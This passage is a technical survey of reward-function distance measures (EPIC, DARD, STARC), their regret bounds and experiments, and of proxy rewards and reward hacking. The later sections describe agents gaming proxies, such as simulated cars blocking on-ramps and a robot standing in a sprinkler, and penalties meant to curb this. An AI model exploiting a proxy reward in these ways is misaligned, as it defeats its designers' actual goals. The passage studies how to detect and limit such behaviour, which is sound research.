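Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one place in the maze, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. That place is behind the wall and far from the agent's start, so random movement seldom leads there, and the expert has no reason to go there. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 under random rollouts, smaller than that of any learned reward. Under expert rollouts it was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage failed as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward.

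The distance rose to 0.397 under the mixture of random and expert behaviour. The expert's moves take the agent around the wall, and the random moves then take it off the direct route to the goal, so some rollouts pass the place where Mirage is wrong.

This failure does not contradict the regret bound. An agent that optimises Mirage spends most of its time at a place that expert rollouts almost never include. K is therefore enormous or infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing even though the distance is tiny. But calculating K requires knowing where the optimal policy for the learned reward would go, which usually means training that policy.

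The reward with a bonus for staying in state 1 behaves the same way. Its distance from R_A is 0.93 under uniform coverage. Agents might instead stay in state 2 on 98 per cent of steps, make the moves 1→2 and 2→1 on 1 per cent each, and never stay in state 1. If the transitions come from these agents and canonicalisation uses the same state frequencies, the distance drops to 0.03, even though an agent that optimises the reward still settles in the wrong state.

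Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage that is broad but limited to plausible transitions. They also tested less sensible choices. When they confined random rollouts to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward, which produces near-expert policies, was 0.705 from the true reward. That is about what one would expect of an unrelated reward, and farther than the AIRL reward based on state and action. When they generated states and next states independently, as if the agent could teleport, the four learned rewards stayed in the right order, but their distances ranged only from 0.40 to 0.63, and EPIC did not distinguish Mirage from the true reward. Of the seven coverage distributions, only the mixture put Mirage more than 0.05 from the true reward.

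The researchers knew where Mirage went wrong because they had designed it. A developer with an unfamiliar reward model can't tell from a low distance alone whether the coverage distribution has missed transitions where the model goes wrong in a similar way. Gleave and colleagues note that the rollout method has the same limitation, because no black-box test of a reward model can reveal its values on transitions outside the test. A low EPIC distance is therefore evidence of agreement only on transitions to which the coverage distribution gives appreciable weight.

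### Distance and performance in later studies

Skalse and colleagues tested EPIC on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. With uniform coverage, the correlation between EPIC distance and regret was 0.778. This supports the link that Gleave and colleagues found in PointMaze, although random rewards may not resemble the errors that reward learning produces.

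Researchers still use EPIC to score learned rewards when a benchmark provides the true reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to vision-language models and reports that fine-tuning brought the models' rewards closer to the true reward in every environment tested. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simpler version for rewards that depend only on the state. For such a reward R(s), canonicalisation gives γ times the difference between R(s′) and its average, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two original rewards.

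Rewards closer to a reference reward do not always produce better-performing policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises it based on the results. On ten robot-arm tasks, the best reward from each round was on average about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four tasks in another simulator, the distances were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Within each set of tasks, however, distance was almost unrelated to the trained policies' scores (rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08). Five rounds of revision also did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

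These results do not refute the regret bound. The coverage came only from competent policies, so it may have missed the places where the rewards differed most. On the robot-arm tasks, the score was the robot's success rate, not its return under the reference reward. The researchers also used the benchmark score to decide when to stop policy training early. When training is short, a reward that guides the agent well from the start can produce a better policy than an equivalent reward that gives little guidance. EPIC does not measure this advantage when it comes from potential shaping, because canonicalisation removes the shaping.

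## STARC metrics, which bound worst-case regret on both sides

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances between reward functions that use the transition dynamics of one environment. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in that environment the same way. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. EPIC has neither property, and neither does DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which adapts EPIC's averages to transitions that the environment allows.

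STARC metrics grew out of a workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, in which Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. They criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc designs that ignore only some of the harmless changes to a reward and fail badly in some settings. All three also co-wrote the STARC paper.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

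The first of the three steps in computing a STARC distance is canonicalisation, which replaces each reward R with a standard version c(R). The function c must be linear and must give two rewards the same standard version exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. EPIC's canonicalisation doesn't qualify because it removes only shaping.

Normalisation then divides c(R) by its size, so that R and 100R end up the same. Any norm n will do as the measure of size, for example the L2 norm or the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. A reward that is indifferent between all policies has a canonical version of zero everywhere, which stays as it is. The last step measures how far apart the two results are:

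d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) ).

Here m can be a norm of the difference or any metric within constant factors of such a norm, such as the angle between the two rewards treated as vectors. By the policy-ordering theorem, only shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling preserve the ranking of policies, so d is zero exactly when the rankings agree.

In their proofs, Skalse and Abate use the canonical version with the smallest possible L2 norm, normalise by the L2 norm and take half the L2 distance. This equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards, and runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. EPIC has the same form, with its own canonicalisation and a weighted L2 norm. Unrelated rewards are at right angles to each other, so they are about 0.71 apart on both scales. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning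 to Misspecification* (2024) puts such pairs at about 0.5, which fits the angle divided by 180 degrees better than half the L2 distance. The paper also notes that almost all rewards are about that far apart.

### Value-adjusted levelling

The canonical version with the smallest norm is expensive to compute. Skalse and colleagues offer a cheaper one, value-adjusted levelling (VAL). One picks any policy π, keeps it fixed for all rewards, and computes

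c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

The average is over the states S′ that action a can lead to from s, and V(s) is the expected return under R of following π from s. The result is how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes action a once and then follows π than when it follows π from the start. This quantity is called the advantage of the action.

Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers both V(s) and the average in the formula by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. S′-redistribution has no effect because the formula uses only averages over the actual next states.

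In the two-state example, if π chooses actions at random, it earns ½ per step on average under R_A, so V is 1 in both states. The canonical reward is 1 + ½ × 1 − 1 = ½ for "go to 2" and 0 + ½ × 1 − 1 = −½ for "go to 1". The shaped reward 0, 3, −4, −1 gives values of 1 in state 1 and −3 in state 2. Its canonical reward for "go to 2" in state 1 is 3 + ½ × (−3) − 1 = ½, the same as for R_A, and the other three canonical rewards also match.

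Adding 10 to R_A for choosing "go to 1" and arriving in state 2 changes no policy's return, because actions always succeed and this transition never happens. V doesn't change either, and the STARC distance between the new reward and R_A is 0. But the EPIC distance between them, using uniform distributions over all combinations of state, action and next state, is about 0.42. That is close to the 0.46 EPIC gives for the reward that penalises leaving state 2, which does rank policies differently.

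Because STARC metrics use the environment's dynamics, the distance between two rewards also depends on those dynamics. The altered reward from the discussion of S′-redistribution gives −1 when "go to 2" succeeds and 6 when it fails. Its STARC distance from R_A is 0 if every action fails a quarter of the time and 1 if actions always succeed. The uniform EPIC distance is 0.88 in both environments.

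### Soundness and completeness

Suppose a designer cares about R₁, but an algorithm optimises R₂ and moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as high under R₂. The designer loses J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). The normalised loss is this difference divided by the range of R₁, which is the gap between the best and worst expected returns that any policy can achieve under R₁. It lies between 0 and 1 whenever the move does harm. The worst-case regret W is the largest normalised loss over all such pairs of policies.

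A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U·d for all pairs of rewards, so a small distance guarantees a small regret. It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that W ≥ L·d for all pairs of rewards, so a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies incurs a large regret. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each give all policies the same expected return. U and L can depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

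Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. The table illustrates this for an agent that starts in state 1 of the two-state example. The distances are calculated using VAL with the random policy, and half the L2 distance. All four equal the EPIC distances because the random policy reaches both states equally often and these rewards depend only on the states.

| Reward optimised instead of R_A | STARC distance | Regret of its optimal policy, as a share of the range | Worst-case regret |
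|---|---|---|---|
| R_A with a penalty for leaving state 2 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Reward for switching state | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| R_A with a bonus for staying in state 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| −R_A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalised reward has the same optimal policy as R_A, yet its worst-case regret is 0.91. An agent that always goes from state 1 to state 2 and leaves state 2 a fifth of the time has an expected return of 20/11 under R_A, out of a possible 2. Under the penalised reward its expected return is 0, the same as that of an agent that never leaves state 1. An algorithm that optimises the penalised reward could therefore switch from the first policy to the second and lose 91 per cent of the range of returns under R_A. EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies, so it would not detect this disagreement.

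The switching reward is further from R_A than the penalised reward is, but has a lower worst-case regret. This is consistent with the theorems, which relate distance to regret only up to constant factors.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof of soundness begins like the proof of EPIC's regret bound. If the normalised rewards are close, optimising one can lose only a little reward under the other. Returning to the original scale multiplies this loss by the size of the canonical reward, n(c(R₁)).

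The proof must still compare this size with the range of R₁. A reward has a range of zero only if it gives every policy the same expected return, and canonicalisation turns every such reward into zero. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards. With finitely many states and actions, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, so the size is at most a constant times the range.

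The proof of completeness is geometric. As in the policy-ordering theorem, a policy's expected return is the dot product of the reward with the policy's list of expected discounted transition counts. The lists for all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, which has n(m − 1) dimensions for n states and m actions. In the two-state example, if the agent starts in state 1, the shape is a triangle. Its corners are the lists for the policies of never leaving state 1, going to state 2 and staying there, and moving back and forth between the two states.

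Projecting the two rewards onto the directions in which this shape extends leaves only the parts that distinguish policies. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between these projections. Because the shape is solid, it contains a ball of some diameter ε. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, two policies lie at opposite ends of a diameter along which the return under R₂ stays the same but the return under R₁ changes. The loss under R₁ is ε times the length of R₁'s projection times the sine of the angle. If the angle is larger, moving across the ball in the direction opposite to R₁'s projection raises the return under R₂ and loses even more under R₁. The worst-case regret therefore grows at least in proportion to the distance.

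### Uniqueness up to constant factors

Any two distances that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁·d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂·d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument with the roles reversed bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

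That conclusion holds for guarantees of this form, but the constants allow large practical differences between metrics. For a reward with N entries, the L1 norm can be anywhere from one to N times the magnitude of the largest entry. The random environments in the paper's experiments have 32 states and four actions, so N is 4,096. Two STARC metrics can therefore disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one.

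### How EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

Gleave and colleagues proved a correct regret bound for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to every pair of policies in which the second reward ranks the new policy at least as high as the old one. Both versions limit the loss to a multiple of the EPIC distance times the size of R₁, but soundness requires a limit based on the range of R₁ instead. Large rewards on steps that never happen increase the size but not the range, so the size can be huge while the range is small.

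In the two-state example, R_A and −R_A rank policies in opposite orders. Adding the same bonus to both for choosing "go to 1" and arriving in state 2 leaves the preferences exactly opposed, so the worst-case regret and the STARC distance are both 1. But the uniform EPIC distance is only 0.09 with a bonus of 10 and 0.0009 with a bonus of 1,000, because the shared bonus is much larger than everything else in both rewards. The original EPIC bound still holds, but it permits a loss of about 121 in an environment where no policy can lose more than 2. A larger bonus doesn't tighten the bound, because it shrinks the distance and increases the size of the reward in the same proportion.

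Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen under any dynamics and with any canonicalisation that removes only shaping. They argue that regret should be measured against what policies can achieve, since an absolute loss means little without a scale. This is convincing when the environment is known. If the dynamics might change, however, the small EPIC distance is somewhat informative. Suppose each action starts to fail a quarter of the time. An agent with either reward now tries to "go to 1" as often as possible because it benefits when that action fails, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their STARC distance falls from 1 to 0, while their EPIC distance is small both before and after the change.

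EPIC also lacks a lower bound on regret. The counterexample is the earlier pair of rewards, which assign 1 and 0.5 in opposite order to the two outcomes of a single action. They rank policies the same way under any dynamics, but the uniform EPIC distance between them is 0.40 in a two-state environment with γ = 0.5. No definition of regret based on the ranking of policies can account for that distance.

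### Objections to DARD

EPIC's canonicalisation averages rewards over states drawn from a fixed distribution. DARD's instead averages over the states that can follow s or s′ in the environment. Skalse and colleagues object to this use of the transition dynamics. DARD's canonicalisation gives the same result for any two rewards that differ by shaping. But the terms it adds to a reward are not a shaping, since one depends on s and s′ jointly rather than on a separate potential for each. So it is unclear whether a reward and its canonical version rank policies the same way, or whether two rewards with the same canonical version share the same preferences. Applying the canonicalisation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

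Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when Skalse and colleagues wrote their paper. They prove that DARD isn't complete, though they don't rule out an upper bound. Their counterexample to completeness has three states in a cycle, and the agent moves to the next state whatever it does. Two reward functions are zero for every possible step. For impossible steps, one rewards the first action and the other rewards the second. All policies do equally well under either reward function, but the DARD distance between the two functions is positive.

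This counterexample relies on comparing the rewards over all combinations of state, action and next state. If the comparison covered only steps that can occur, every term in it would be zero. Even then, the underlying problem would remain in other environments, because the joint term in DARD's canonicalisation pairs a state that can follow s with one that can follow s′, and the environment may allow no step between them.

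### The test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures, including regret itself, track regret in small random environments. They combined six canonicalisation options, including no canonicalisation, with different norms for normalisation and distance. The discount factor was 0.95, and an action could typically lead to about five of the 32 states.

Two random rewards are almost always nearly unrelated, so comparing only such pairs would have produced few small distances. The researchers therefore moved from one random reward to another in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with each step. With 16 pairs of rewards in each of 192 environments, this produced 49,152 comparisons. They defined regret as the average loss when each reward's optimal policy replaces the other's, as a share of the range. This is milder than the worst-case regret in the theorems.

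The table gives the correlation with regret for the main canonicalisations. "Weighted" means each step counts in proportion to its transition probability, so impossible steps have no effect. VALPotential is VAL without averaging over next states, so it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. The last column covers only measures that include normalisation.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | L1, then weighted L1 | Lowest to highest over all norms |
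|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.515 | −0.048 to 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.052 to 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 to 0.861 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 to 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 to 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, which EPIC and DARD originally used, STARC achieved a correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Switching to the L1 norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. VAL also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. VAL's correlation never fell below 0.707 when the rewards were normalised, whereas a bad choice of norms reduced EPIC's to almost zero. This stability is consistent with the fact that all STARC metrics agree up to constant factors.

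The lead over the best alternatives is much smaller. VALPotential, which is not a STARC metric, had the highest correlation, and DARD with a weighted norm did slightly better than STARC with the L2 norm. Removing S′-redistribution seems to help much less once the norm excludes impossible steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes the improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal.

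The way the researchers generated rewards probably also helped STARC. They drew a separate random reward for every combination of state, action and next state, and about 84 per cent of these combinations were practically impossible. EPIC and DARD with unweighted norms still compare the rewards for those combinations, even though they have no effect on behaviour. Rewards that people write or learn usually vary less from one next state to another, so STARC's advantage may be smaller for them.

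### Estimates in a continuous environment

In large environments, VAL must use an estimated value function. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target, with an 11-dimensional state and a two-dimensional action. They trained a neural network to predict the returns of a random policy, sampled transitions, and compared the true reward with four others. They did not halve the L2 distance in this experiment, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

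| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. The estimate for an equivalent reward was 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 rather than 1. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to summing absolute values, which makes all noise count as positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Errors in the two value functions would explain both results if they are largely unrelated, because such errors pull the correlation between any two rewards towards 0.

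The researchers consider the errors unimportant for ranking rewards, but the errors matter a great deal to a developer who has a single learned reward and wants to know whether it is safe to optimise. By comparison, Gleave and colleagues' EPIC estimate for an equivalent pair was below 0.001, although they tested it in PointMass, a much simpler task.

### How complete the answer is

Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure distance between rewards. The theorems support this only for a finite environment with known dynamics, and for regret over all pairs of policies.

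The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Their proofs repeatedly use the fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors. This is false in infinite dimensions, so extending the theorems to continuous environments would need a new argument. One can still compute a STARC distance in a continuous environment, as in Reacher, but the theorems don't guarantee that it bounds regret.

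The strong definition of regret is appropriate if training may stop at any policy, as it often does in practice. It is too strict for someone who can reliably find the optimal policy, because they would lose nothing by using the penalised reward despite its distance of 0.46. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances.

The STARC paper doesn't regard the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, because VAL needs only sampled transitions, which an evaluator can collect from the environment where the agent will work. But the evaluator then needs access to that environment. EPIC's bound is loose, but it doesn't require this access.

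Nyanhongo and colleagues find it somewhat contradictory to compute value functions for a method meant to avoid training policies, since evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as finding a good one. They limit their own work to measures that don't need such evaluation. But VAL can use a random policy that never changes, so it avoids the search for a better policy and the failures that come with it. It must still estimate a value function for every reward being compared, and that estimate was probably the weak point in Reacher.

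Like EPIC, STARC needs a reference reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances of this kind for offline evaluation when the data include the true rewards. Proofs don't require a known reward, because the true reward can be a variable. Skalse and Abate use STARC this way to study how much error a wrong model of human behaviour can cause in the reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning. Such proofs involve no estimation noise, and a constant factor seldom changes their conclusions.

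## What a proxy's agreement with the true reward guarantees

A proxy reward is a reward that an agent optimises in place of the true one, usually because nobody can write the true one down. Developers often have evidence that the two agree on ordinary behaviour. But average agreement, however close, does not rule out reward hacking, in which the agent finds behaviour that scores well under the proxy and badly under the true reward. Agreement does limit the damage if the agent's states and actions stay close to those on which developers checked the proxy. Developers can also use a bound on the distance between the two rewards to decide when to stop training.

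### No imperfect proxy is safe for all policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. This condition is weaker than having the same policy ordering, because two policies can tie under one reward and differ under the other.

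In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together.

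Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing the other half. This policy is worth 0.5 on average, both to the owner and under the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but 0 under that proxy, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, either they order the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is geometric, like the proof that STARC metrics are complete. Expected return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which lists the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state, and these measures fill a solid shape. If neither reward gives every policy the same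 return, each has an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two arrows point in different directions, a step along the first minus the second raises the first return and lowers the second. The solid shape has room for a small step of this kind, and the two rewards rank the policies at the step's ends in opposite orders.

Excluding bad policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return. That set still contains a small solid region, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies, for which the theorem holds too. The theorem fails for finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. If at least two policies in a finite set have different occupancy measures, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent. Rotating the reward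 vector until two policies first tie gives such a partner, because no pair has yet reversed its order.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. But two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders only make hacking possible. The policies may differ very little in true return, or training may never lead from one to the other. Their definition also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to discover by optimising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and call for approximate and probabilistic versions. STARC's soundness is approximate in this sense, since it bounds the loss instead of requiring it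 to be zero.

### Correlation over a reference policy's visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A designer who wants self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In this example, the reference policy imitates human driving. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

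Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense, and calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

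Unlike EPIC, this definition compares the rewards without canonicalising them, so shaping can change r without changing the preferences. Suppose the reference policy in the two-state example acts at random and starts in either state with equal probability. Shaping R_A with Φ(2) = −4 gives rewards of 0, −1, 4 and 3 on the four moves. The shaped reward's correlation with R_A is about −0.24, so it does not qualify as a proxy, even though it gives the same preferences as R_A.

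### One bad state in a thousand

A proxy can correlate highly with the true reward even when maximising it produces the worst possible policy. Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 visits by the reference policy, the proxy and the true reward are both +1 half the time and both −1 the other half. In the remaining visit, to a rare state, the proxy is +10 and the true reward is −10. The correlation over these visits is about 0.82. If the agent can choose freely where to spend its time, the policy that maximises the proxy always visits the rare state and receives a true reward of −10 per step, while the best policy receives 1.

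The proxy's mean absolute error looks even more reassuring than the correlation. It is only 0.02, because the proxy is wrong by 20 in one visit out of 1,000. A test set of 1,000 independent visits has a 37 per cent chance of missing the rare state, in which case the measured error is 0 and the measured correlation is 1. The same weakness explains why EPIC failed to detect Mirage, the hand-written reward tested in a maze.

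A low enough mean error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. If the mean error is ε and every state and action has a probability of at least δ in the data, the error at any one of them is at most ε/δ. Optimising the proxy then loses at most 2ε/δ in true reward per step. In the example, this limit is 2 × 0.02/0.001 = 40, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 11. To guarantee a loss below 1, the mean error would have to be less than 0.0005. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions have states rare enough to permit the maximum loss. A low test error, or a high accuracy on a benchmark for reward models, therefore means little unless we know how often the data include the states an optimised policy would visit.

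The size of the rare errors relative to the rare successes also matters. Several mathematical versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, depend on this comparison. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers selecting outcomes with ever higher proxy scores. Selection remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption in earlier work that the error is independent of the goal. It finds that dependence does not change the type of effect when extremes of both are very rare. It also gives an example in which only the goal's extremes are very rare and too much optimisation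 does harm.

### A bound and a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose visits resemble those of the reference policy π₀. Let J and J̃ be the average true and proxy reward per step, with discounting, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the visits of π₀. For any policy π that never does anything π₀ never does,

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)]/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

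The χ² divergence measures how much the two occupancy measures differ. To compute it, one divides π's frequency for each state-action pair by π₀'s, averages this ratio over π's visits, and subtracts 1.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the visits of π₀. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The residual therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain, and the rest of that gain is r times the gain in the true reward.

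Maximising the right side of the bound is equivalent to maximising J̃(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). The right side is zero for π₀, so a policy that maximises it earns at least as much true reward as π₀, but possibly no more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on π₀ under both rewards, but the right side is not positive for any policy.

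Developers who train language models from human feedback commonly use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio. It therefore grows much more slowly when the agent starts to favour something the reference policy seldom does. The table compares the two penalties in the example with the rare state. The χ² penalty has the strength λ given by the bound. The KL penalty is multiplied by a constant and subtracted from J̃. That constant is the one that works best for the true reward, which a real designer would not know.

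| Policy | Share of visits to the rare state | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 100% | 10 | −10 |
| Proxy with the KL penalty | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Proxy with the χ² penalty | 1.9% | 1.17 | 0.79 |

The χ² penalty lets the agent stop visiting the −1 states entirely while limiting the rare state to about 2 per cent of its visits. If a KL penalty were weak enough to let the agent stop visiting the −1 states, the agent would visit the rare state far more often.

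The penalty commonly used for language models also compares action probabilities in each state rather than occupancy measures. The two comparisons are equivalent when a model gives a single response to a prompt, but over many steps, small changes in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually pushes glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities, however strong, fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

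### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and in the insulin simulation, it prioritized saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a tomato-watering robot also received proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. For the language model, a smaller reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

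In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward over the reference policy's visits, and optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking. Occupancy measures are hard to compute directly, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The language model has only one χ² result because the two kinds of penalty coincide for it.

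| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy of states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
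| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The occupancy penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. Good pandemic policies may require behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, and the penalty discourages such behaviour whether or not it is harmful.

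The evidence for using χ² rather than KL is weaker than the evidence for using occupancy measures rather than action probabilities. For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was within the variation between training runs. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state. The table also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it shows results for the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength this way and must estimate r instead.

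### The angle between rewards and when to stop

Whether reward hacking occurs also depends on the path training takes. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy more strongly. They quantified the disagreement between the two rewards with a STARC metric, which is the angle between the reward vectors after projecting them onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary.

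The researchers generated grid worlds, cliffs, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards and made a series of proxies that changed gradually from one to the other. They then increased the optimisation pressure, taking the policy from nearly random to nearly optimal. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure counts drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often hacking occurs in practice. But the experiments do show that many hackable proxies cause no such drop.

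The geometry of occupancy measures explains why optimising a proxy can raise or lower the true return. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape, and training roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy within it. The route starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the route reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and continue along that face. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may head more than 90 degrees away from the true reward. The true return then falls while the proxy return is still rising. This becomes more likely as the angle between the rewards or the amount of optimisation increases.

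This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. For each training step, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance moved in occupancy measures, and stops before the first step for which this rate would be lower than sin θ times the length of the proxy's projected arrow. The rate equals that length times the cosine of the angle between the step and the arrow, so training stops when this angle would exceed 90° − θ, which is 60° for θ = 30°. A step beyond that angle would lower the return under some reward within θ of the proxy.

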